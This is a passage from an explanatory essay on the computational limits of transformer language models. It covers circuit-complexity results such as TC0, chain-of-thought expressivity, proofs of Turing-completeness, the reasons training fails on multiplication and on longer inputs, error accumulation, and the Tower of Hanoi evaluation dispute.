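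The proof assumes that each number inside the model has a length in bits proportional to the logarithm of the text's length. For a million tokens, that is a small multiple of 20 bits. More precision wouldn't help much, because David Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to levels of precision that "go far beyond what is practical". Li, Liu and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that with a fixed number of bits, one pass stays within AC0, a smaller class that has no majority gates.

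The limit arises because transformers process all positions at once, which also makes them quick to train. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have a similar limit.

### Tracking five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps two of them at a time. Swapping positions 1 and 3 changes ABCDE to CBADE, swapping 3 and 5 then gives CBEDA, and swapping 4 and 2 gives CDEBA. A ball under cup E would move from position 5 to position 3. The task is to read a list of swaps of any length and give the final order.

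*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses this problem to show what a single pass can't do. Many practical tasks have the same structure, such as following who holds which coin in a story, working out a variable's value after a series of assignments, or tracking a chess game from a list of each move's starting and finishing squares.

To track the cups, we need to know the order of the swaps, not just how many times each one was made. With a light switch, we only need to know whether the number of presses was odd or even. With cups, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 turns ABC into BCA, while the same swaps in reverse order give CAB. For three or four cups, we can still break the problem into a few stages that each require only counting. Five is the smallest number of cups for which this is impossible.

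The formal argument uses a second class, NC1. Its circuits have gates with at most two inputs, but their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. NC1 contains everything in TC0. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that the five-cup problem is "complete" for NC1, meaning that a very simple procedure can turn any problem in NC1 into a list of cup rearrangements. If fixed-depth circuits could track five cups through every possible list, they could therefore solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

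Almost all complexity theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is even an open question whether TC0 contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five cups through lists of every length in one pass.

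Some alternatives to the transformer have the same limit. Merrill and colleagues proved that S4 and Mamba, two state-space models that compress earlier text into a running summary, also stay within TC0. In their experiments, a recurrent network, which updates its internal state after each item it reads, learned a closely related task with a single layer, but transformers, S4 and Mamba couldn't learn it with a fixed number of layers. A small change to the state-space design removed the problem, so the limit doesn't apply to every model that keeps a running summary.

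### How far one pass can get

The words "every length" matter because a transformer with L layers can combine 2^L swaps. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement, which we can work out without knowing where the cups started. The first layer can therefore combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, the second can combine pairs into fours, the third can combine fours into eights, and so on.

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) examined the internal activity of transformers trained on this kind of task and found that the models had learned either this method or a variant that first computes whether the overall rearrangement is odd or even.

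Ten layers of this kind would handle 1,024 swaps. GPT-3's 96 layers would in theory handle about 8 × 10²⁸, far more than any context window could hold. This idealised figure assumes one layer for each doubling and no mistakes. Still, if a large model loses track after fifty swaps, the theorem doesn't explain the failure, because six layers could have been enough.

### Writing the steps down

A simpler solution, and the one most people would use, is for the model to write the new order as a token after each swap: CBADE, CBEDA, CDEBA. To produce the next order, it needs only the latest one and the next swap. There are 120 possible orders and ten possible swaps, so a table of 1,200 entries covers every case. The model runs through all its layers again for each token, so the number of steps it can do in sequence grows with the length of the list.

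This doesn't contradict the TC0 result. Merrill and Sabharwal pointed out in 2022 that their proof doesn't cover a model that rereads its own output. GPT-type models always do this, so the limit applies to each token they produce, not to the architecture as a whole. The limit matters mainly when someone asks for an answer without intermediate steps.

Li, Liu and colleagues showed that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed precision that writes T intermediate tokens can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. The model writes the gates' outputs one at a time, reading each gate's inputs from earlier tokens. For the five cups, a number of tokens proportional to the number of swaps is enough.

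Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, analyzed what a transformer can compute as it writes more intermediate tokens. The table gives their main results for an input of n tokens, starting with a single pass and no intermediate tokens.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Whether a light is on after n presses |
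| About log n | Little more, if anything | No useful example known |
| About n | Every problem that needs only a fixed number of internal states | Five cups, for any number of swaps |
| About n² | Some problems that also need a record of places visited | Whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | Systems of linear equations |

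These results also show that with t tokens of working, a transformer can do no more than an ordinary computer could in roughly t² steps. A problem that takes a computer exponential time will therefore take a transformer exponential time too. Even a polynomial number of tokens can be impractical. If the number grows as the cube of the input length, an input of length 1,000 needs a billion tokens.

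### Running any program

A transformer can run any program if there is no limit on how much it can write. The usual proof shows that it can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. The machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads one cell at a time. At each step, a fixed table of rules determines what to write in the cell, which way to move and which internal state to enter next. Turing machines are slow, but with unlimited tape they can compute anything a modern computer can. A system that can imitate every Turing machine is called Turing-complete, or universal.

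A transformer can simulate a Turing machine by using its own text as a record in place of the tape. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol the head wrote and the direction it moved in one step. To produce the next token, the model adds up all the moves so far to find where the head is now. It then searches back for the last time the head was in that cell and reads the symbol it wrote there. Finally, it applies the machine's rule table, which the person constructing the proof has built into the weights.

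All proofs of this kind depend on idealised assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 construction needs numbers whose precision grows slowly as the text gets longer. It also uses "hard" attention, which gives weight only to the highest-scoring positions, whereas the softmax in real models gives every position some weight. It needs two smaller changes to the standard design, one that stops each position from attending to itself and one that lets a layer normalise selected parts of its input. The construction of Li, Liu and colleagues uses ordinary softmax and fixed precision, but it stores information about the particular problem in the model's position codes, so longer computations need a larger model.

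*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof of universality for softmax attention in a model of fixed size. Softmax is good at measuring what fraction of the tokens are of a given kind, but not well suited to finding one exact place in a long text. The proof therefore replaces the Turing machine with a counter machine, which stores a few whole numbers and can only raise them, lower them or check whether they are zero. A counter's value is the number of "up" tokens minus the number of "down" tokens, so the model never has to locate a tape head. To handle arbitrary inputs, the model also needs information about the distances between tokens. Without this, the model in the proof couldn't even recognise palindromes.

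This method is extremely slow because a counter machine has to store the contents of a whole tape as one enormous number and change it in small steps. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) calculate in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that the number of tokens grows exponentially with the length of the computation. If every step of the original program doubled the number of tokens, a program of 100 steps would need about 10³⁰ tokens.

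Brösamle and Eckstein's own proof is closer to real models. It uses softmax attention and very low precision, but lets the number of layers and their width grow with the logarithm of the text's length. They calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, would be precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. The table compares the four proofs for a program that runs for t steps.

| Proof | Attention | Size of model | Precision | Tokens written |
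|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Hard | Fixed | Grows with log t | Proportional to t |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | Softmax | Grows slightly faster than t | Fixed | Proportional to t log t |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | Fixed | Grows in proportion to t | Exponential in t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | Grows with a power of log t | Almost fixed | Proportional to t |

All four proofs also assume that the context window can hold everything the model has written, but real windows are finite. Only a finite number of different texts fit in a fixed window, so a model that always picks the most likely token must either stop or eventually repeat itself. Strictly speaking, then, no actual GPT-type model is Turing-complete. Neither is a laptop, since its memory is finite, but we call laptops universal because we could always add more memory. A harness that saves notes outside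 the window extends a transformer's memory in much the same way.

Brösamle and Eckstein also analyse a model that periodically writes a summary and continues from the summary alone, much like the setting that condensed long histories in OpenAI's tests on ARC-AGI-3. The window then has to hold only what the program currently needs to remember. They trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by trial and error, writing out each step. Six-layer models without summaries did poorly when trained on puzzles needing up to about 16,000 tokens. Adding two layers fixed this, as their theory predicted, while doubling the numerical precision made almost no difference. A 12-layer model that wrote summaries solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles, each of which took between one and nine million tokens.

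### Barriers to discrete reasoning

Chen, Liang and Lin reached a less favourable conclusion in *Transformer-Based Large Language Models Are Not General Learners* (2023), where they proved that a transformer of constant depth can't faithfully carry out every prompt above a certain complexity. But a limit like this holds for any machine restricted to a fixed amount of computation, including a laptop that has to stop after one second.

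*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, a survey by Oracle researchers (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), makes a broader case that transformers fail at exact, rule-based tasks because of their architecture, and "not merely from training or data deficiencies". Its three reasons concern depth, the passing of information between positions, and smoothness.

The argument from depth is the TC0 result, and the survey accepts that writing out intermediate steps greatly extends what a transformer can do. A brain has a similar limit when it has to answer quickly. Neurons take at least about a millisecond to fire, so only a few hundred can fire in sequence in half a second, and nobody could follow a thousand swaps in that time. With more time, a person can follow the swaps one by one and remember the latest order. A brain can do this because its activity feeds back into itself, and a transformer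 gets a similar effect by rereading what it has written.

The second argument wrongly assumes that information can move only one position per layer, which would let a model with M layers carry a digit across at most M columns when it adds two long numbers. Attention can reach any earlier position in a single layer, and Li, Guo and Andreas's method for tracking swaps depends on such jumps. In addition, a carry reaches a given column if some column to its right produces one and every column in between adds up to at least 9. A circuit can check this for all the columns at the same time, so addition doesn't need a slow chain of carries and is well within TC0.

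According to the third argument, neural networks compute smooth functions, whereas the right answer to an exact problem can change abruptly, so small errors grow from step to step. If each step doubles the error, it is about a million times larger after twenty steps. But the same reasoning would rule out pocket calculators, whose circuits work with continuous voltages. Calculators avoid the problem because each component corrects small errors in voltage before they can build up. Transformers can do this too. In Brösamle and Eckstein's construction, a small network inside each layer rounds any value within a quarter of −1, 0 or 1 to exactly that number. Writing a token also removes small errors, since "CBEDA" is the same token whether the model scored it slightly or far above the alternatives.

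The remaining risk is that the model chooses the wrong token altogether. If it gets each swap right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of completing a thousand swaps without an error. People also make mistakes in long calculations, and they check their work. Yuan and colleagues say that the limits in their discussion of smoothness are not unique to transformers.

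### A finite set of outputs

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* that a transformer can produce only a finite number of different output sequences, so almost all sufficiently long sequences are impossible for it to produce, whatever the prompt.

Counting ordinary prompts shows the basic reason. If a model always picks the most likely token, each prompt leads to exactly one output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰ ten-token prompts but 50,000¹¹ eleven-token outputs, so at most one in 50,000 of those outputs can come from a ten-token prompt. Picking tokens at random could still produce one of the other outputs, but never with a probability above one half.

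Meyer and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the prompt may consist of any lists of numbers and not only those that stand for real tokens. The number of different outputs is then at most

$$\left(1+\frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

Here m is the number of lists in the prompt, d is the length of each list, r is the largest size the numbers can reach, and ε is the smallest difference the model can detect. Doubling the prompt length doubles the output length at which most sequences become unreachable.

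To test this, they froze several small language models and searched for prompts that would make a model reproduce a chosen text exactly. For a given number of lists, the search nearly always succeeded on texts up to a certain length and quickly began to fail on longer ones. That length grew in proportion to the number of lists, as predicted. Their simplest formula overestimated it by a factor of about 8 to 20, which is reasonable for an upper limit.

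This result applies to any deterministic machine, because a program that receives m bits and nothing else can produce at most 2^m different outputs. The result also applies to a brain, if noise makes very similar brain states indistinguishable. It means that short instructions can't specify every possible long text, a limit that has little to do with intelligence.

The claim that the total is finite even for prompts of unlimited length is more surprising and depends on a stronger assumption. The argument treats a prompt as a blend of its tokens and assumes that the model can't distinguish two blends that are close enough together. In a prompt of a million tokens, changing one token alters the blend by only a millionth, which the model might not detect. Meyer and colleagues call this assumption "non-trivial", but show that a weaker one is enough. The result doesn't contradict the proofs of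 universality, because those allow the model's precision or size to grow with the text, whereas here both are fixed.

They connect this theorem with transformers' difficulty in copying long strings. Models they trained to copy strings of up to 50 tokens did so almost perfectly at short lengths, then failed abruptly on longer ones. But the theorem's limit is far too high to explain this. It grows roughly as (1 + 4r/ε)^d. Even if the part in brackets were only 10 and d only 100, the limit would be about 10⁹⁹ tokens, and in GPT-3 d is 12,288. The real limit could be much lower, but the proof gives no reason to expect it at a few hundred tokens. The models were never trained on longer strings, so their training is at least as likely a cause.

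Meyer and colleagues expect their limits to hold for any architecture with bounded internal values and finite precision, which would include a laptop or a brain working from its own memory. But a laptop can copy a file much larger than its memory by reading it in pieces, and a person can copy out a book by looking back at the page. A harness that fed a transformer the string one piece at a time would let it copy long strings in the same way.

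### What universality is worth

If a computer program could reproduce what a brain does, a transformer with enough memory could run that program. This answers the objection that producing one token at a time is the wrong kind of process for general intelligence, since any computation can be done that way.

But universality is a common property. Jiang and colleagues rely on a result that goes back to Marvin Minsky in 1961, which shows that a machine needs only to read its input and keep two counters to be universal. If a brain is computable, such a machine could simulate one too, given enough time. Nobody regards this machine as a promising route to general intelligence, so universality isn't evidence that transformers are one.

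The proofs also assume that someone already has the program. In the usual construction, the person who sets the weights supplies the rule table, and the transformer only looks up symbols and keeps a record. To run a brain this way, we would first need a complete emulation of one, which we could run directly on a computer without the transformer.

Simulating a brain this way would also be extremely slow. Suppose that simulating one neuron for one millisecond took only one token, which is very optimistic. One second of thought would then take 86 trillion tokens for the brain's 86 billion neurons. At 100 tokens per second, generating them would take about 27,000 years. A GPT-type model that became generally intelligent in practice would have to use a far more efficient computation, and universality does not show what that computation is or whether training could find it.

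## Why do models fail at tasks their architecture can perform?

Even if a proof shows that an architecture has the expressive power to perform a task, training may not find the right weights. This is a problem of learnability. A model that has learned the right method may still make small errors in applying it, and a few of these can ruin a long piece of work. Researchers have mistaken both kinds of failure for limits of the architecture.

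### Learning to multiply

For years, multiplying long numbers was a standard example of something language models couldn't do. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) reports that experiments with multiplication and similar tasks led Dziri and colleagues to suggest in 2023 that language models lack the expressive power to chain simple operations together. But multiplication is in TC0, so the theorem about the depth of a single pass doesn't rule it out.

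In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained the same small network in two ways to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. The network had two layers with four attention heads each and started from random weights. The training set had 80,800 problems, with every number written units first, as in hand calculation.

In ordinary training, each example contained only the two numbers and their product. The other method, implicit chain of thought, began with examples that also showed the partial products and running totals. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens of these steps, until only the question and answer were left. In the test, both models had to answer without writing any steps.

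The model trained on disappearing steps scored 100% on 1,000 new problems. The ordinarily trained model scored about 1%, although it got about 81% of individual digits right. Training for 60 passes instead of 13 made no difference, and a network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

To find out why, the researchers looked at what each digit of the answer depends on. Call the digits of the two numbers a₀, a₁, a₂, a₃ and b₀, b₁, b₂, b₃, starting from the units. The total for column k is

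$$\hat c_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j+r_{k-1}$$

where r is the carry from the column before. The last digit of this total goes into the answer and the rest is carried. For 8,331 × 5,015, the fourth column from the right adds four products, 40 + 3 + 0 + 5, and a carry of 1. That makes 49, so we write 9 and carry 4. The carry in turn depends on all the columns to the right.

The ordinarily trained model quickly learned the last two digits of the answer, which depend on the fewest products, and the first, which can be estimated from the leading digits of the numbers being multiplied. It later learned the third digit from the right, but never the middle four. Changing a digit in the question often had no effect on middle digits that should have depended on it. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had reached a point where no small change to the weights led towards the right method.

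The successful model had found an efficient method. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at various positions in the text, and its second layer collected the products needed for each column. The researchers then taught the original network to multiply without showing it any written steps, by also training it to predict the column total at each digit. Its accuracy rose to 99%.

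The architecture was therefore capable of the task, and the ordinary training objective caused the failure. But both remedies came from people who already knew how to multiply, so they don't help with a task whose intermediate steps nobody knows. The evidence that size doesn't help also covers only small networks, since Bai and colleagues cite an earlier model with two billion weights that reached 95% accuracy.

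*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the diagnosis, arguing that multiplication involves distant digits only because we write numbers in a line. If we lay out the products of all the digit pairs in a grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a specialised network with 321 adjustable numbers can multiply. This is a good argument that the representation affects how hard a task is to learn, but transformers can still learn multiplication with the digits in a line, as two of Bai's networks did.

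### Learning a rule with a missing piece

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, tested whether training can recover part of a rule that the examples never show directly. The task is to predict how a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes from one step to the next. A cell becomes 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns, so the rule is a table with eight entries. Gray withheld one entry by excluding from the training loss every prediction where that pattern occurred.

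Suppose the missing pattern is 101, which should give 0. Changing any one of its cells produces 001, 111 or 100, all of which give 1. Guessing from the most similar known patterns therefore gives 1, which is wrong. Gray proved that several standard methods of interpolation, which predict new cases from their similarity to known ones, must fail in this way, scoring 0% when random guessing would score 50%.

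The training data did contain indirect evidence about the missing pattern. The model had to predict four steps in a row, using each prediction as the input for the next, so a wrong value for that pattern would cause later errors in cells that counted towards the loss. Gray checked that two steps of data are enough to deduce the pattern's correct value.

The best two-layer transformers got the withheld entry right 100% of the time, but only 8 of 80 training runs succeeded within 50 passes through the data. When Gray trained for 220 passes on the patterns where runs had failed at first, 47 of 60 runs succeeded.

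The model's success depended on how it was trained. In a version with 32 patterns, eight of them withheld, the average score was 96.7% when the model passed its exact probabilities from step to step. The score fell to 65.5% when it first rounded them to 0 or 1, and to 63.1% when it predicted only one step. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 62.5%.

GPT-type models don't normally train by passing probabilities forward, so Gray also tried ordinary token-by-token training on a different task. The model had to identify which two operations connected a set of numbers and write out the calculation. Each training run left out one of the 49 possible pairs of operations. On the four omitted pairs that Gray analysed in detail, average accuracy ranged from 28% to 73%, while nearest-neighbour guessing scored 0%. Accuracy fell sharply when the training data left out the intermediate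 results.

Gray notes that the networks were tiny, the tasks were artificial, and the proof that interpolation scores 0% covers only the odd-or-even rule. The experiments show that a transformer can go beyond interpolation, but they do not show that any particular language model does so, that ordinary text provides a clear enough training signal, or that larger models will keep improving.

### Inputs longer than those in training

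A model may also learn a method that works only for inputs about as long as its training examples. For example, Meyer and colleagues' copying models did well on short strings but failed abruptly on longer ones. Doing well on inputs longer than those in training is called length generalisation, and transformers are often bad at it, even when they write out their steps.

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical explanation in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers*. They consider an idealised learner that sees every correct worked example up to some length and chooses a simple transformer that fits them all. Earlier research showed that this learner will extend a method to longer inputs if the method can be written in C-RASP, a small formal language based on counting symbols. Kraus and colleagues prove that C-RASP programs with a fixed vocabulary can't solve problems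 outside TC0, even if they write out intermediate steps.

This is surprising because written steps let a transformer with the right weights go beyond TC0 and track five cups through any number of swaps. But if that task is outside TC0, the idealised learner is not guaranteed to find a method that works at every length. For some schedule of ever longer training and test lists, it will keep failing on the longer lists.

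Part of the difficulty is finding the right place in a long text. To update the cups for the 45th time, the model has to find the 45th swap, which is hard if no training list was that long. Kraus and colleagues give each place its own label, which they call a signpost token, so the model can find the place by searching for its label.

The latest value of something that has changed many times is also hard to find, because attention tends to blend all the earlier mentions. The proof gets around this by having the text record changes as well as values. If a cell starts at 0, and the text records three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, the cell must now contain 1, so the model only has to compare two counts. The proof shows that, with this way of recording changes and an unlimited supply of signposts, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine, and that its method will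 work on longer inputs.

They also trained six-layer transformers on sequences of up to 30 items and tested them on up to 60. When the models had to decide whether the number of 1s was odd or even, recording changes worked well at twice the training length, while a plain chain of thought failed. In a five-object version of the cup problem, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding a record of changes improved the results further. These figures come from the best three training runs, so a typical run may have done worse. Putting signposts in the prompt also generally helped three existing language models without further training.

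The theorem doesn't prove that every real model will fail on longer inputs, because ordinary training differs from the idealised learner. An unlimited vocabulary is unrealistic but unnecessary, since a model with a context window of N tokens needs only about N/2 signposts. The harder problem is that many real tasks have no obvious set of places to label or changes to record. But the remedy changes only the notation and not the layers, so the barrier is in learning the task rather than in the architecture.

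### Small errors that add up

A model that has learned the right method can still make slips. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, popularised the argument that these slips make token-by-token generation unreliable for long tasks. If each step fails with probability e, then the probability that n steps all succeed is

$$P(\text{success})=(1-e)^n$$

With e = 0.001, this calculation gives the earlier 37% chance of getting through a thousand cup swaps. For 10,000 steps, the chance is less than 0.005%. On this view, even a model that rarely gets the next step wrong will almost never complete a very long task.

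If a model makes an error on 0.1% of steps and nothing corrects them, it has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. If a check catches and repairs 99% of the errors, the rate falls to 0.001% and the chance rises to about 99%. The chance still falls exponentially as steps are added, but it doesn't drop to 37% until 100,000 steps, a hundred times as many as before. The conclusion that models can't complete long tasks therefore assumes that nothing corrects their mistakes. A model that generates one token at a time can still correct them by rereading its work, running a test or starting again.

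The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose a model makes errors at an average rate of 0.001 per step, but all of them occur in one attempt out of ten, where the rate is 0.01. The other nine attempts are perfect, so the chance of completing 1,000 steps is about 90%, rather than the 37% the formula gives for the same average rate.

Even if the formula is right, it also implies that a slight gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of getting through 69 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693. A test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points.

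Sinha and colleagues also found that a model is more likely to make mistakes if its context already contains its own earlier mistakes. Larger models were no less prone to this, but reasoning before answering reduced it. The effect makes recovery harder, which is a reason to correct errors early or keep them out of the context. It doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, because it begins only after the first error.

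### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In 2025 a dispute broke out over whether reasoning models fail at long puzzles because they reason poorly, because they make slips or because of how researchers test them. The best-known of these puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks, arranged by size with the largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can't go on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for three disks and 255 for eight.

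*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, this began at about seven or eight disks. The models also began to write less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, even though they were well short of their output limit. Giving them an explicit algorithm didn't help. The researchers suggested that current approaches might be "encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

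Lawsen (2025) blamed the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus. In another of the puzzles, River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. Apple had used a boat for three people, which makes the puzzle unsolvable with six or more pairs, and had given the models a score of zero for not solving those versions.

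Lawsen also argued that the models had cut their Hanoi answers short to avoid writing enormous lists. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models did this with very high accuracy in a small number of trials. This shows that the models could produce the right algorithm, but not that they could carry out its 32,767 moves themselves.

The argument about length is weaker than the one about River Crossing. By Lawsen's corrected estimate, the models had room for 12 or 13 disks, but most failed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues also reported in their revised paper that the first wrong move came early, around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks. A model that stops to save space would leave its list of moves unfinished, but it wouldn't make an illegal move near the beginning.

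Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which tested up to eight disks, also concluded that output length limits were not the main problem.

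When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini only on solvable versions of River Crossing, by contrast, it reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Unsolvable versions in the original test therefore caused some of the reported collapse. But Shojaee and colleagues pointed out that the models they tested had already begun to fail with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, so the unsolvable versions don't explain all the failures.

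The Hanoi failures were real, but the models seem to have failed at carrying out a method rather than finding one. They could write the algorithm as a program, and giving them the algorithm made no difference. Apple's test also required only a list of moves. A model that doesn't write down where the disks are has to work out their positions from everything that came before in order to choose the next move, much as it would if it were tracking cups without recording their order.

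### Why accuracy seems to collapse

If errors were independent, accuracy should fall steadily as tasks get longer. In the Apple results, scores are instead near-perfect on small puzzles and then drop suddenly. Raju and Netrapalli offer an explanation that doesn't require reasoning to break down. They suggest that attention is slightly inaccurate, so each position also draws a little on irrelevant tokens. These inaccuracies accumulate over a long text, but the model writes a wrong token only when their total passes a threshold. Below the threshold, picking the most likely token removes the error completely.

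Their formula for the accuracy a on a task of length c is

$$a=\frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\;\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\,\frac{q}{2rc^{2}}\right)$$

Here r measures the amount of noise, q is roughly the number of different ways to go wrong, and Γ and γ are the complete and incomplete gamma functions. When q is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this case with one where errors are independent, with both adjusted to give 50% accuracy at length 100.

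| Length of task | Independent errors | Accumulating errors (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 800 | 0.4% | 1.1% |

Because errors accumulate, a model's scores stay near perfect over a wide range of task lengths and then fall steeply. Nothing about the model changes where the fall begins, but a researcher who saw only the scores could easily mistake it for the limit of the model's reasoning.

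Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted most of the results well, while the one for independent errors did not. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt gave a simple rule for choosing each move and labelled the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed along the predicted curve.

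The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it follow one specified method, its results fitted the formula again.

The researchers can adjust two numbers in the formula for each model and task, so it could fit well even if the explanation is wrong. A version that assumes uncorrelated inaccuracies in attention fitted about as well, so the data don't show exactly how the errors build up. The tests also covered only repetitive calculations and models from 2025.

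The explanation led the researchers to predict that labelling the digits should help the model attend to the right ones. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each number as a polynomial, so that 7,869 became 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, and then multiply the polynomials. The powers of x mark each digit's place, much as signpost tokens do. With this method, Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

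### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025, a system built from a small language model solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a cheap OpenAI model that doesn't produce a long chain of thought before answering, and asked it for only one move per call. Each prompt contained the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, so no call had to deal with a long history. The model replied with the next move and the new position.

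To correct errors, the software asked the same question several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. Suppose each reply is right with probability p and the wrong replies all agree with each other, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the probability of getting all s steps right is

$$P(\text{success})=\left[1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right]^{-s}$$

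If the model has a 0.999 probability of getting each step right, a system without voting would have less than one chance in 10⁴⁵⁵ of completing the puzzle. If an answer must lead by three votes before the system accepts it, the probability of completing the puzzle is about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

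Voting works only if the model doesn't repeat the same mistake across replies. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, Meyerson and colleagues found none that the model got wrong twice. In the full run, however, some steps were much harder than others for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The software also discarded replies that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because these often came from confused reasoning. This greatly reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

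This result shows that errors don't inevitably ruin every long task for a system built on a GPT-type model. But the system relied heavily on its harness. People had divided the puzzle into steps, supplied the strategy and written the software that counted the votes. Language models suggest this strategy more often than any other for this puzzle, but this model didn't have to come up with it during the run, so the experiment tested only whether the model could follow instructions accurately.

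Many tasks are harder to divide into small steps, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be broken into small enough steps at all. Voting also works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a model usually makes the same mistake at some step, asking it more times makes that mistake more likely to win the vote.

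## How can you tell whether a failure lies in the test, the training or the architecture?

A model that fails a test may still be able to do the task under other conditions, whereas one clear success shows that it can. Gwern Branwen, a writer who experimented at length with GPT-3, wrote in 2020 that "sampling", which means drawing answers from a model, "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence".

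That summer the programmer Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 how many eyes a foot has, and it answered two. The answer seemed to show a lack of common sense, but nothing in Lacker's prompt had suggested that GPT-3 could reject a question. Other users then wrote a prompt whose examples answered nonsense questions with "yo be real". With that prompt, GPT-3 gave the same reply to most new nonsense questions and still answered sensible ones, so it could tell them apart.

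Repeated failures put an upper limit on a model's likely success rate under the same conditions. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p is more than about 3/n. After a hundred straight failures, a success rate above 3% is therefore unlikely. But the rate could be very different with another prompt or more reasoning time.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) describes the problem using the distinction in linguistics between competence and performance. Competence is what someone knows or can do, and performance is what they do on a particular occasion. A person who knows English well can still lose track of a long sentence when tired. Firestone argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction, and he calls for "species-fair"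 comparisons that put both under similar constraints.

The distinction can also become an excuse, because a defender of language models could blame every failure on performance. To guard against this, we can ask how likely a model with no architectural limit would be to fail the same test. Call that probability f. A model that does have the limit is certain to fail, so by Bayes' rule a failure changes the odds as follows:

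$$\frac{P(\text{limit}\mid\text{failure})}{P(\text{no limit}\mid\text{failure})}=\frac{P(\text{limit})}{P(\text{no limit})}\times\frac{1}{f}$$

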